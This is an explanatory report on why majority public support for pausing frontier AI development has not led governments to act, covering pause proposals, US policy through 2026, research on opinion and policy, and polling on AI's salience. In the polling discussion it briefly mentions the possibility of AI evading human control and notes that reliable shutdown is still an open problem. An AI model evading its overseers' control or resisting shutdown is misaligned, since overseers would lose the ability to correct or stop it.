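# Why broad public sympathy for AI pauses has not moved governments

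## What an AI pause is and how public opinion reaches governments

An AI pause is a government-ordered halt on training artificial intelligence (AI) systems above some level of capability or computing power, either for a fixed time or until developers meet stated conditions. The proposal became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter. The letter called for a six-month stop to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). Polls in the United States and elsewhere have since found majority support for a pause or something close to it, but governments have declined to order one.

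### Terms

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models of their time. Developers train them by running huge quantities of data through specialised chips. The computing power this takes, or compute, is the part of the process outsiders can most easily measure. A regulator can count chips and estimate the size of a training run before it ends, but nobody can be sure in advance what the finished model will be able to do. Many proposals therefore set their threshold in compute, although they aim to limit capability.

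Superintelligence means AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental work. Roussel and colleagues, who use game theory to study when states would choose to stop developing it, use a similar definition and acknowledge that experts have not agreed on one. The US government now also uses the term for AI in general. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of an era of super intelligence. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that "Super Intelligence", or SI, is now the government's preferred name for AI in its documents and communications. A federal document about SI may therefore concern a model that nobody considers superintelligent. Proposals to ban superintelligence use the older meaning.

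### Four proposals under one label

Pollsters and politicians often treat four different proposals as one. One would immediately stop training above a threshold until developers showed that their systems were safe, and let it resume when a regulator accepted the evidence. Its effect would depend almost entirely on who judged the evidence and by what test. The 2023 letter proposed a simpler pause that would have ended after six months regardless of the evidence.

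A ban on superintelligence would not affect today's models and would constrain developers only as they approached the prohibited level. The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. A ban with such conditions is similar to a pause and differs mainly in the level of capability at which it applies. Officials enforcing it would also have to decide when a model was close to superintelligence, which has no agreed definition.

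A cap on training compute lets developers train any model that stays under a set limit, without anyone having to judge whether the model is safe. A cap near the size of today's largest training runs would work almost like a pause for the leading companies, while a much higher one would have no effect for some time. Even a tight cap would slow progress without ending it, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same compute.

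Ordinary safety rules let training continue but impose requirements such as tests before release, outside audits or liability for harm. These rules can be strict. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff proposed in late 2026, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as a full licensing regime, but the developer could still train the model.

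The draft SAFE AI Act, an American proposal from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, falls into more than one of these categories. It is mostly a set of safety rules, but it would also empower CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing frontier models. Officials could use that power to impose a compute cap or a slowdown (a coordinated reduction in the pace of development that does not stop it), or they could choose not to use it.

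Merging these proposals makes it hard to measure how far policy is from public opinion. Someone who mainly wants the government to test AI models may well tell a pollster they support a pause, and a politician who votes for testing can then claim to have done what the majority asked.

### The gap in December 2026

As of 6 December 2026, no national government appears to have adopted an AI pause or a cap on training compute. In the United States, 64 per cent of people told pollsters that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, but Congress has passed no AI-specific safety law and the president has refused to slow development. In September, the leaders of 21 other countries and the European Commission went further than the United States, calling for mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body, though not a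 pause (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The same month, the technology commentator Michael Parekh, drawing on New York Times reporting, described governments around the world as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting" (*AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, 2026). He also noted that OpenAI had paused training for a second time since July. No government had ordered that pause, and the company could reverse it at any time.

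### Official US policy since 2023

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first broad federal attempt to oversee frontier models. It required developers to report safety test results to the government for training runs above 10^26 operations, but it did not cap the size of those runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and told his agencies to draw up a plan for keeping American dominance in AI. The plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, came out that July. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) describes it as a blueprint for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny.

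In June 2026 the administration partly changed course. Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The same month, the administration barred two of Anthropic's advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. It used export control law because it had no AI safety statute. This is the closest Washington has come to stopping a frontier model, and it shows that the executive can act without Congress when it wants to. But the ban covered only one company's products and did not restrict training.

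In September the heads of several leading AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown. Trump dismissed their warnings as a hoax and accepted a set of promises instead. On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers internal controls, independent audits and a board committee to review progress. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

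Trump then created a task force to deal with the companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). It set its first deadlines on 3 December. By the end of that month, each signatory is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

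Congress has drafted but not passed SAFE, MONITOR and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only SAFE has a Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. Trump opposes federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that advances in AI had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach.

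### Routes from opinion to policy

Public opinion reaches governments most directly through elections. Voters can replace officials, and officials who fear this may adjust beforehand. Either way, the issue must have salience, meaning weight in people's attention and votes, which is distinct from what they tell pollsters. An official who expects a large majority to vote on other issues loses little by ignoring its view on AI.

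Opinion can also change what governments discuss. Legislatures have time for only a small share of the proposals before them, and committee chairs, party leaders and the president can each block a proposal. Political scientists call a stage where this can happen a veto point. A sudden, visible harm may push a neglected issue up the agenda. In John Kingdon's account of policy change, a law becomes likely when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood come together.

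The third route is access to officials, which favours people who can get a meeting. The September accord came out of a roundtable between Trump and the companies' chief executives. Companies with such access may influence policy without improper pressure, because officials need them to explain the technology. Trump told reporters after the roundtable that it was very hard for anyone from outside to get into the models because they were so complex.

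Matsusaka (2024) measured how often American state legislators vote the way the majority in their district wants. In some states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a public vote on a law the legislature has passed. Matsusaka used the results of such votes on 32 laws in nine states to identify each district's majority view, then compared it with 4,094 votes that legislators had cast on the same laws. Legislators sided with their district's majority 66 per cent of the time. By direct measures, finished policy matches majority opinion only about half the time. Some of the loss may therefore happen outside legislators' final votes, for instance when a bill never reaches one. The comparison is loose, though, because laws that provoke a petition are unusually contentious.

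### How often majorities get their way

The best-known national figures come from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 in which pollsters asked Americans whether they favoured a proposed change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, recorded which way the main interest groups leaned, and checked whether the change took place within four years. The change took place in 588 cases, or 33 per cent.

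Even large majorities often fail to get the policy changes they want. In a debate reported by the University of Michigan's CPS Blog, Page said that changes favoured by 80 per cent of Americans happen only about 40 per cent of the time. Bashir (2015), who reanalysed the data, put the figure at 47 per cent for changes that at least 80 per cent of middle earners wanted. Changes that neither middle earners nor the affluent favoured still happened 23 per cent of the time, so overwhelming support roughly doubles the chance of adoption, to just under half.

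Gilens and Page drew a stronger conclusion, that average citizens have almost no independent influence. The preferences of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted policy outcomes when analyzed separately. In a statistical model that included all three, and so estimated each group's influence independent of the others, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the coefficients for the affluent and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56.

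Bashir showed that this result is fragile. The preferences of middle earners and the affluent are so alike (a correlation of 0.78 even after correction for survey error) that the model cannot reliably separate them. When he simulated data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, the method estimated it at practically zero in more than a fifth of trials. The model explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the rich win* that the rich and the middle agree on more than 90 per cent of policies, and that the rich get their way in 53 per cent of the remaining cases. Peter Enns argued in *Relative policy support and coincidental representation* that policy ends up roughly where it would if the middle class did have influence.

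These objections seriously weaken the claim that ordinary opinion counts for nothing, but not the finding that matters most for AI, which is that majorities often fail to get changes they favour. The affluent often fail too. Changes that at least 80 per cent of them wanted were adopted 52 per cent of the time, which Bashir reads as a bias towards the status quo that affects everyone.

State policy shows a similar pattern. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared their estimates of public opinion in each American state with the state's actual policy on 39 issues in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education. Higher support made a policy more likely, but policy matched majority opinion only half the time. In *Popular Control of Public Policy*, Matsusaka found a match 59 per cent of the time on ten prominent issues across the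 50 states, 9 points better than random choice. Matsusaka (2025) reports that the usual result of such studies is a match about half the time.

Lax and Phillips found that state policy matches public opinion more closely on salient issues. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* (2018) tracks seven health and immigration policies over time. The mismatch between policy and opinion on these had shrunk somewhat, and states were more likely to move towards the majority's position when the majority was larger.

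So it is common for a majority to want a policy and not get it, as has happened with an AI pause. Support is around 60 per cent, well short of 80, so if AI were a typical issue, the chance of adoption within four years might be about one in three. Four years from the 2023 letter will not have passed until March 2027. The size and duration of the gap still need explaining. Congress has not enacted even the mildest of the four proposals for frontier models, federal policy moved away from oversight in January 2025, and the refusal to slow down has continued despite a public request from the industry's own leaders. Governments elsewhere have not ordered a pause either, which suggests causes that several countries share.

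### A test for the explanations

People have offered at least eight explanations for the gap, and nearly all of them sound plausible when the only fact to explain is that no pause exists. But they imply different things about how AI should compare with other issues, one place with another, and earlier years with later ones. The table lists these implications.

| Explanation | Across issues | Across places | Over time |
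|---|---|---|---|
| Polled support is soft | Majorities that hold up against counter-arguments win more often than equally large ones that do not | Governments go further where support holds up | Policy moves when support hardens, even if the headline figure stays flat |
| AI has low salience | Governments act on the AI questions voters rank high | Governments go further where voters rank AI higher | Policy moves as AI climbs among voters' priorities |
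| No disaster has occurred | Restraint on other technologies followed visible harm | Countries that suffer harm act first | Little happens, then a sharp change follows a disaster |
| Industry money blocks action | Restraint passes where no rich industry pays to oppose it | Places with less AI lobbying go further | Resistance grows with spending |
| Officials fear falling behind China | Limits that cost no ground to China pass | Countries outside the race resist less | Resistance eases if China accepts similar limits |
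| Economies depend on AI investment | Rules that leave spending alone pass | Governments that lean less on AI for growth go further | Resistance eases if the boom ends |
| Officials doubt the risk | Officials act on the AI harms they believe in | Governments with more worried officials go further | Policy shifts when officials leave or change their minds |
| No policy window has opened | Proposals with a finished text and a committed sponsor go first | Systems with fewer veto points act sooner | Laws come in short bursts |

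Company money and salience, meaning how much voters care about an issue, are easiest to tell apart in cases where they would lead to different outcomes. Restrictions on data centres, the buildings that house the chips, hurt many of the same companies as a training pause would. If local governments adopt these restrictions while national governments refuse a pause, company money cannot fully explain the refusal, and salience becomes a more plausible explanation.

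Only a few countries host developers of frontier models. A pause anywhere else would have little economic cost and prevent little frontier development, so restraint there is weaker evidence than it seems. The explanations also interact. Campaign money can keep an issue out of voters' minds, and an official whose state depends on AI investment has a reason to doubt the risk. A comparison may therefore show that one factor is not enough on its own without showing that it has no effect.

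## How firm the polled support for a pause is

If most people who endorse an AI pause in a poll would be satisfied with something milder, governments are defying public opinion less than the headlines suggest. American polls have produced very similar headline figures, though their questions differed a great deal.

### The headline polls

The most quoted figure comes from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Sixty-four per cent supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. Respondents rated several approaches separately, and 73 per cent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. The two figures total 137 per cent, so at least 37 per cent of respondents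 supported both. These positions are compatible, since slow development could follow a pause, but the overlap looks more like a general wish for restraint than a choice of policy.

The same survey produced a second figure of 64 per cent, which is easy to confuse with the first. This was the share who wanted companies either to hold off on building superhuman AI until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, or never to build it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that 30 per cent chose "never". Only 5 per cent wanted companies to build it as quickly as possible.

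Verasight, a polling company, sponsored its own survey of 1,509 adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025. It asked about "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last "until stronger regulations are in place". The question attributed the idea to "some experts" and gave no argument against it. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports 67 per cent in favour, 16 per cent opposed and 17 per cent unsure.

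In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the proposal as a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it. Voters had to accept or reject the two measures together, so the result does not show how many wanted only one of them.

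Two other polls that month asked about the pace of development. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent chose "too fast", a quarter thought the pace about right and 8 per cent too slow. NORC recruits its panel by random selection, which makes this sample more trustworthy than one made up of volunteers. But thinking that AI is developing too fast does not imply support for any particular policy. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

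The three pause questions also differed in when the pause would end. Verasight's pause would last until there were stronger regulations, and the Sanders-Casar pause until a new federal regulator had set rules. People who mainly want rules can support either without wanting development to stop for long. The Future of Life Institute's pause would last until developers proved their systems safe, which could take many years. Yet support was similar, at 67, 68 and 64 per cent, so the end conditions do not seem to have mattered much to respondents.

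### The same ban against two alternatives

The clearest evidence that support for a halt is soft comes from an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute, a research and polling group, asked twice about the same temporary ban, which would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than existing ones until further research proved that such systems would be safe. This ban is close to the immediate pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey.

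Voters chose the ban by 63 per cent to 17 when the only alternative was no regulation. They rejected it by 66 per cent to 21 when the alternative was "regulatory guardrails", which would require companies to build safety measures into their most advanced models. The ban's wording hardly changed between the questions, but its support fell by 42 points, or two-thirds. The table compares these results with others from the same survey, using the full wording and figures in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

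| What voters had to judge | For (%) | Against (%) | Democrats for (%) | Republicans for (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63 | 17 | 73 | 56 |
| The same ban, or mandatory guardrails | 21 | 66 | 26 | 18 |
| Mandatory guardrails, or no regulation | 78 | 8 | 82 | 77 |
| Formal safety review, with a warning about red tape and slower innovation | 65 | 19 | 64 | 66 |
| Government security testing, with a warning about state influence and slower development | 59 | 23 | 56 | 65 |
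| Bill requiring companies to run safety tests, partly to stop "bad actors" | 71 | 13 | 72 | 72 |
| Safety standards shared with other countries, with a warning that China would carry on | 55 | 26 | 55 | 49 |
| Agree or disagree: no smarter-than-human AI until companies show they can control it | 82 | 8 | 84 | 83 |

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says the ban's win over no regulation "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition", which is a fair reading of the 63 per cent. The 21 per cent is also hard to take at face value, because the question described the guardrails generously, as addressing extreme risks that included the use of AI to create bioweapons and the possibility of AI evading human control. Anyone who believed that description had little reason to want a ban as well. Much of the dispute between the two sides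 is about whether companies can deliver such protection, and the institute's report notes that academic researchers have long treated reliable shutdown as an open problem. More people would probably have supported the ban if the question had said the guardrails might fail.

The ban would also have applied just above the level of today's systems, whereas the 82 per cent agreed with holding back AI smarter than humans. A voter could consistently reject the ban and still support holding back smarter-than-human AI.

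### Costs, China and friendly descriptions

In a question that mentioned no drawbacks, 78 per cent of respondents supported mandatory guardrails and 8 per cent opposed them. When questions about similar measures included warnings about red tape, slower innovation or government control, support ranged from 59 to 71 per cent and opposition from 13 to 23. The warnings may not account for the whole difference, because the measures also varied. Every measure still had majority support.

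But all of those drawbacks fall on companies or on the speed of American innovation. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, cites a Gallup finding that 80 per cent of Americans want the government to put AI safety first even if development slows. People who already think AI is moving too fast would hardly see slower development as a drawback. The AI Policy Institute and Verasight did not ask anyone to weigh a pause against something they might personally lose, such as a medical treatment or part of their savings. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 83 per cent of respondents called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts, so support for a pause might well be lower if the question mentioned delayed cures.

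Support for restraint is also lower in questions that mention China, but a majority still favours it. The AI Policy Institute's question about shared international standards included the objection that adversaries such as China would continue without restrictions. Support was 55 per cent, the lowest for any measure that the survey asked people simply to support or oppose. The same question warned about foreign influence over American companies, which may also have lowered support. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, about eight in ten preferred careful development to rapid advancement, even though the question named China. In an earlier AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, 75 per cent of voters in both parties preferred a careful, controlled approach over a race.

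But none of these questions described an American pause that left Chinese developers free to continue, which is the possibility officials raise when they refuse a pause. Around 60 per cent of the Future of Life Institute's respondents thought that competing with other countries was a good reason to build advanced AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly under half of adults in the AP-NORC poll called competing with China highly important, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Support for a pause by the United States alone would probably be lower than support for a pause in general.

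A favourable description may also raise support. In June, 59 per cent supported government security testing, while 71 per cent supported a bill to make companies test their own models, although both questions gave arguments for and against. The bill was stricter because it was compulsory, but its description said the tests would ensure that bad actors could not turn the systems into weapons, which is hard to oppose. Some of the gap may instead reflect suspicion of the government, because the less popular proposal put government experts in charge.

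### Why the answers move

Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. It is more common among people who know or care little about the subject. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to agree or disagree with three statements in favour of controlling AI, including one that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. Between 82 and 86 per cent agreed with each, and acquiescence would have raised all three figures. Pollsters can check for this by giving half the sample an opposing statement, but the institute did not.

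Bryson Gillette scored respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey on how well they knew what AI could already do. Among the 15 per cent with the lowest scores, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach, but 39 per cent supported unrestricted development, so at least some of them probably supported both.

Sponsors can affect results without falsifying anything, because they choose the questions, the alternatives and which findings to emphasise. A campaign group that wants a pause found majority support when it asked about one. The AI Policy Institute's report highlights mandatory standards, and its survey included six paired choices with some form of required safeguard. In all six, more respondents chose the safeguard. The report also describes partisan differences as negligible and gives the widest as 11 points, on export controls. But its toplines show a 17-point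 gap on the choice between a ban and no regulation, the question on which Democrats were most in favour of stopping development.

Still, sponsorship can't explain the majority for a pause. Verasight, which does not campaign on AI, found about as much support as the Future of Life Institute did. Sympathetic sponsors do not always get the highest numbers, either. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, conducted for a new group launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Half of them thought that AI was moving too fast, compared with 64 per cent in AP-NORC's poll. They also ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.

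Many people have never considered an AI pause before a pollster asks about one, so they make up an answer from the question's wording and their general feeling about AI. Survey researchers call such answers pseudo-opinions. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 34 per cent of adults said they knew "just some" about AI and 19 per cent said "hardly anything". In Verasight's poll, 36 per cent strongly favoured the pause, 31 per cent somewhat favoured it, 11 per cent somewhat opposed it, 5 per cent strongly opposed it and 17 per cent were unsure. Nearly six in ten adults therefore had a weak view or none, though those with a strong view favoured the pause by about seven to one.

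Even when people improvise their answers, those who feel uneasy about AI will usually choose whichever option sounds more cautious. This would explain why polls with very different questions keep producing similar majorities. It would also explain why the ban did so badly against guardrails, since both options sounded cautious but only the ban made anything illegal.

### An early replication

In spring 2023, after the open letter calling for a pause, the polling company YouGov tried three wordings of a pause question and found support between 58 and 61 per cent, with 19 to 23 per cent opposed. In April the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults a deliberately more neutral question. One of YouGov's versions had said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, while the new question said only that "some" had and summarised the opposing view of other technology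 leaders. Support was lower, at 51 per cent, with 25 per cent opposed, 20 per cent neutral and 4 per cent who did not know.

Rethink Priorities suggested that the neutral framing accounted for the difference. That may be right, but a counter-argument alone seems to have had little effect, since one YouGov version included a short statement of opposition and still found 60 per cent support. The replication also drew its respondents from a different online pool and weighted them by a different method, which could account for several points of the difference. Among people who took a side, about two-thirds supported the pause in the replication, compared with about three-quarters in that YouGov version.

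The pause polls differed by 7 to 10 points, but polls differed far more on whether AI would do more good than harm. In the survey, 48 per cent of adults expected more good than harm, whereas a Monmouth University poll a few months earlier had found only 9 per cent. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves and had offered fewer gradations between good and harm. Although the pause results were closer together, Rethink Priorities warned that people might be giving pseudo-opinions, and found that 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives.

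### What recurs across polls

Public unease about AI has lasted. Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since, including in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Only 9 per cent were more excited in the latest survey. The 2023 replication took place while opinion was still changing, which may be another reason it found less support for a pause than polls in 2025 and 2026.

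Judgements about pace are similarly steady. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent held this view in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's figure seven months later. Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16 per cent chose. The AP-NORC results list no such group, and more people in them think the pace is about right (27 per cent against 19) or too slow (8 against 2). If undecided people in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the other answers, few of them chose "too fast", so support for that answer does not seem to depend on guessing.

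Different pollsters also find demand for AI rules. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 per cent in April 2025. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 40 per cent of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent and another 37 per cent very urgent. Neither result depends on an unusual sample or on wording chosen by a campaign group.

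Knowing more about AI seems to make people more cautious about it but not more supportive of a pause. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 79 per cent of people who scored high on knowledge of what AI can do considered possible human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those who scored low. But the high scorers' favourite approach was regulation like that for pharmaceuticals, and an immediate pause was not among their top three. If Americans learn more about AI, their support for strict rules could grow while their support for a pause does not.

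Majorities in both parties want caution, although the parties have moved apart in some respects. Data for Progress found that 72 per cent of Democrats, 70 per cent of independent and third-party voters and 63 per cent of Republicans supported the Sanders-Casar proposal. Around the start of June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. In the September AP-NORC poll, the figures were 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. The wider gap could come from differences in the samples, but other polls suggest it is real. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans regard AI's risks as very serious.

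Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 per cent in late 2024 to 44 per cent in August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 per cent. Even so, 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Republican support for a pause may be less secure, because voters often follow their party's leaders and Trump publicly rejected a slowdown in September.

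### What voters would settle for

In polls, most voters prefer mandatory safety rules to a ban on more powerful systems, and a ban to no regulation. Support for caution and rules persists across pollsters and parties, and after respondents hear counter-arguments, but support for halting development weakens when rules are offered as an alternative.

A minority of people want a halt in its own right. Twenty-one per cent chose the ban over guardrails, 30 per cent said that companies should never build superhuman AI, and 36 per cent strongly favoured Verasight's pause. These questions measure different things, so they give only a rough range, from a fifth to a little over a third of adults. Support for a ban on local data centres was firmer. It fell 19 points, from 57 to 38 per cent, when voters could choose data centres with AI guardrails instead, while support for the general ban fell 42 points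 in the same kind of test.

An elected official could reasonably conclude from this that voters do not insist on an AI pause, and the soft support explains much of why none exists. It explains much less of why Congress has not passed mandatory rules, which voters consistently put first. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65 per cent preferred required government review of the most advanced models and 22 per cent preferred voluntary review, yet the administration adopted voluntary review that same month. Even very large majorities often fail to get the changes they want, but the wording of the question does not explain why the government ignored this one.

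## How much AI weighs in voters' choices

Low salience could explain both the missing safety rules and the missing pause, because a person can hold a firm view on AI and still vote based on the price of groceries. Weakly held support does not explain the missing safety rules.

### Why officials can ignore a large majority

Suppose that 64 of every 100 voters want an AI pause and that three of them care about it more than any other issue. An official who refuses risks losing about three votes. Some of those three would have voted against the official anyway, and others will find that the opponent also refuses, so the real loss may be one vote or none. If the refusal pleases a large local employer, the official may even gain votes. This calculation changes only if many more people choose candidates based on AI, or if the race is so close that one vote in 100 decides it.

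Officials have to guess how many such voters there are, and in early 2026 their guesses were low. In Punchbowl News' April survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the November midterms. Among them, 93 per cent picked inflation and the cost of living, and 6 per cent picked AI or data centres. Democratic and Republican staff hardly differed.

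In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared corporate takeover rules in several European countries and Japan. He found that managers of large companies usually got the rules they wanted while voters paid no attention. Managers understood the subject better than legislators, and they had lobbyists to follow every draft. When an issue drew wide public attention, as executive pay did, politicians had a reason to overrule them.

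AI fits only part of this description, since the press covers it constantly. But rules for frontier models are at least as technical as takeover law, and few people vote on them, so companies keep much of the advantage Culpepper described. According to a 2016 study of other issues by Barabas, cited in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), elites and institutions do more than public demand to determine policy when salience is low.

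### Where AI ranked in 2026

Pollsters got very different answers about AI's weight because they asked very different questions. The table starts with a question about AI alone and ends with questions that made voters choose. Balara reported the Fox News figure. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives the AP-NORC and Gallup figures. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) gives those from NBC, the AP Voter Poll and the polling company TrueDot.ai. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) gives the figure from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm.

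| Poll in 2026 | Question | AI or data centres | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May | How urgent is federal action on AI regulation? | 77% extremely or very urgent | No other issue |
| NBC exit poll, November | Was this a crucial or major factor in your vote? | 56% (23% crucial) | Government corruption 90%, cost of living 89% |
| AP-NORC, October | Is this among the most important issues for your vote? | 35% | Economy 85%, health care 69%, Iran war 64% |
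| Gallup, October | Is this extremely important to your vote? | 30% (data centre construction) | Iran war 47% |
| AP Voter Poll, November | Was this crucial to your vote? | About 25% (data centres) | Cost of living and corruption, about half each |
| TrueDot.ai, October | Which issue matters most to your vote? | 3% (data centres) | 14th of 15 issues |
| Cygnal, November | What drove your vote? | 1% | Last place |

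Respondents to the Fox News poll could call AI regulation urgent without giving anything up. Voters aged 65 and over were the most likely to do so, at 84 per cent, compared with 69 per cent of those under 30. Older Americans also turn out more reliably, so worried people staying at home can't explain the gap between how urgent voters say regulation is and how they vote.

Voters ranked the economy, health care and the war in Iran highest in Gallup's survey (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Gallup asked about the construction of data centres, not AI safety. Most of the election surveys have the same limitation, and NBC's combined the two topics.

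The 56 per cent in NBC's exit poll led to a dispute about how much data centres mattered in the election. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) treats the result as proof that they were a top issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important one. Lundry, who ran a tracker of local data centre votes, thinks the cost of living decided the election and that data centres were the part of that issue voters could see.

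TrueDot.ai's experiment on its own question wording favours Lundry's reading. The company randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked "how much" only of people who said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33 per cent reported an influence. Many people will say an issue influenced their vote if they are asked only how much it did. Exit polls that list factors and ask voters to grade each one therefore probably overstate the influence of all of them, though this does not explain why AI and data centres came so far behind corruption.

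OpenAI paid for the TrueDot.ai survey and had an interest in a low number. But Cygnal's result was even lower, and AI also came last in the September poll for Alex Bores's group, which had no reason to play down the issue.

No pollster in the table repeated its question through the year, so the polls do not give a precise trend. When voters had to choose a single issue, AI or data centres came at or near the bottom in September, October and November. In May, when Napolitan News Service (2026) let voters answer in their own words, the economy led with 28 per cent, and Iran, foreign policy and war together drew 24 per cent. AI was not among the leading answers. The company heads' September call for a slowdown does not seem to have changed this. Views of AI even improved slightly afterwards. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 46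 per cent viewed it favourably and 45 per cent unfavourably in early October, compared with 42 and 51 per cent a month before.

By the autumn, though, a large minority counted AI or data centres as one reason among several. The congressional staff surveyed in April had the ranking right but may have missed this secondary influence, which could matter in a close race. In the Ohio Senate contest, Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". Brown won by about five points, though it is not known how many votes the advertisements moved.

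### Neither party owns the issue

Political scientists say a party owns an issue when voters trust that party more than its rival to handle it. A party gains by talking about the issues it owns, because voters who start to care about them become more likely to support it. Democrats had this advantage on health care costs in 2026. EconoTimes cites a September poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 42 per cent of registered voters trusted Democrats on those costs and 22 per cent trusted Republicans.

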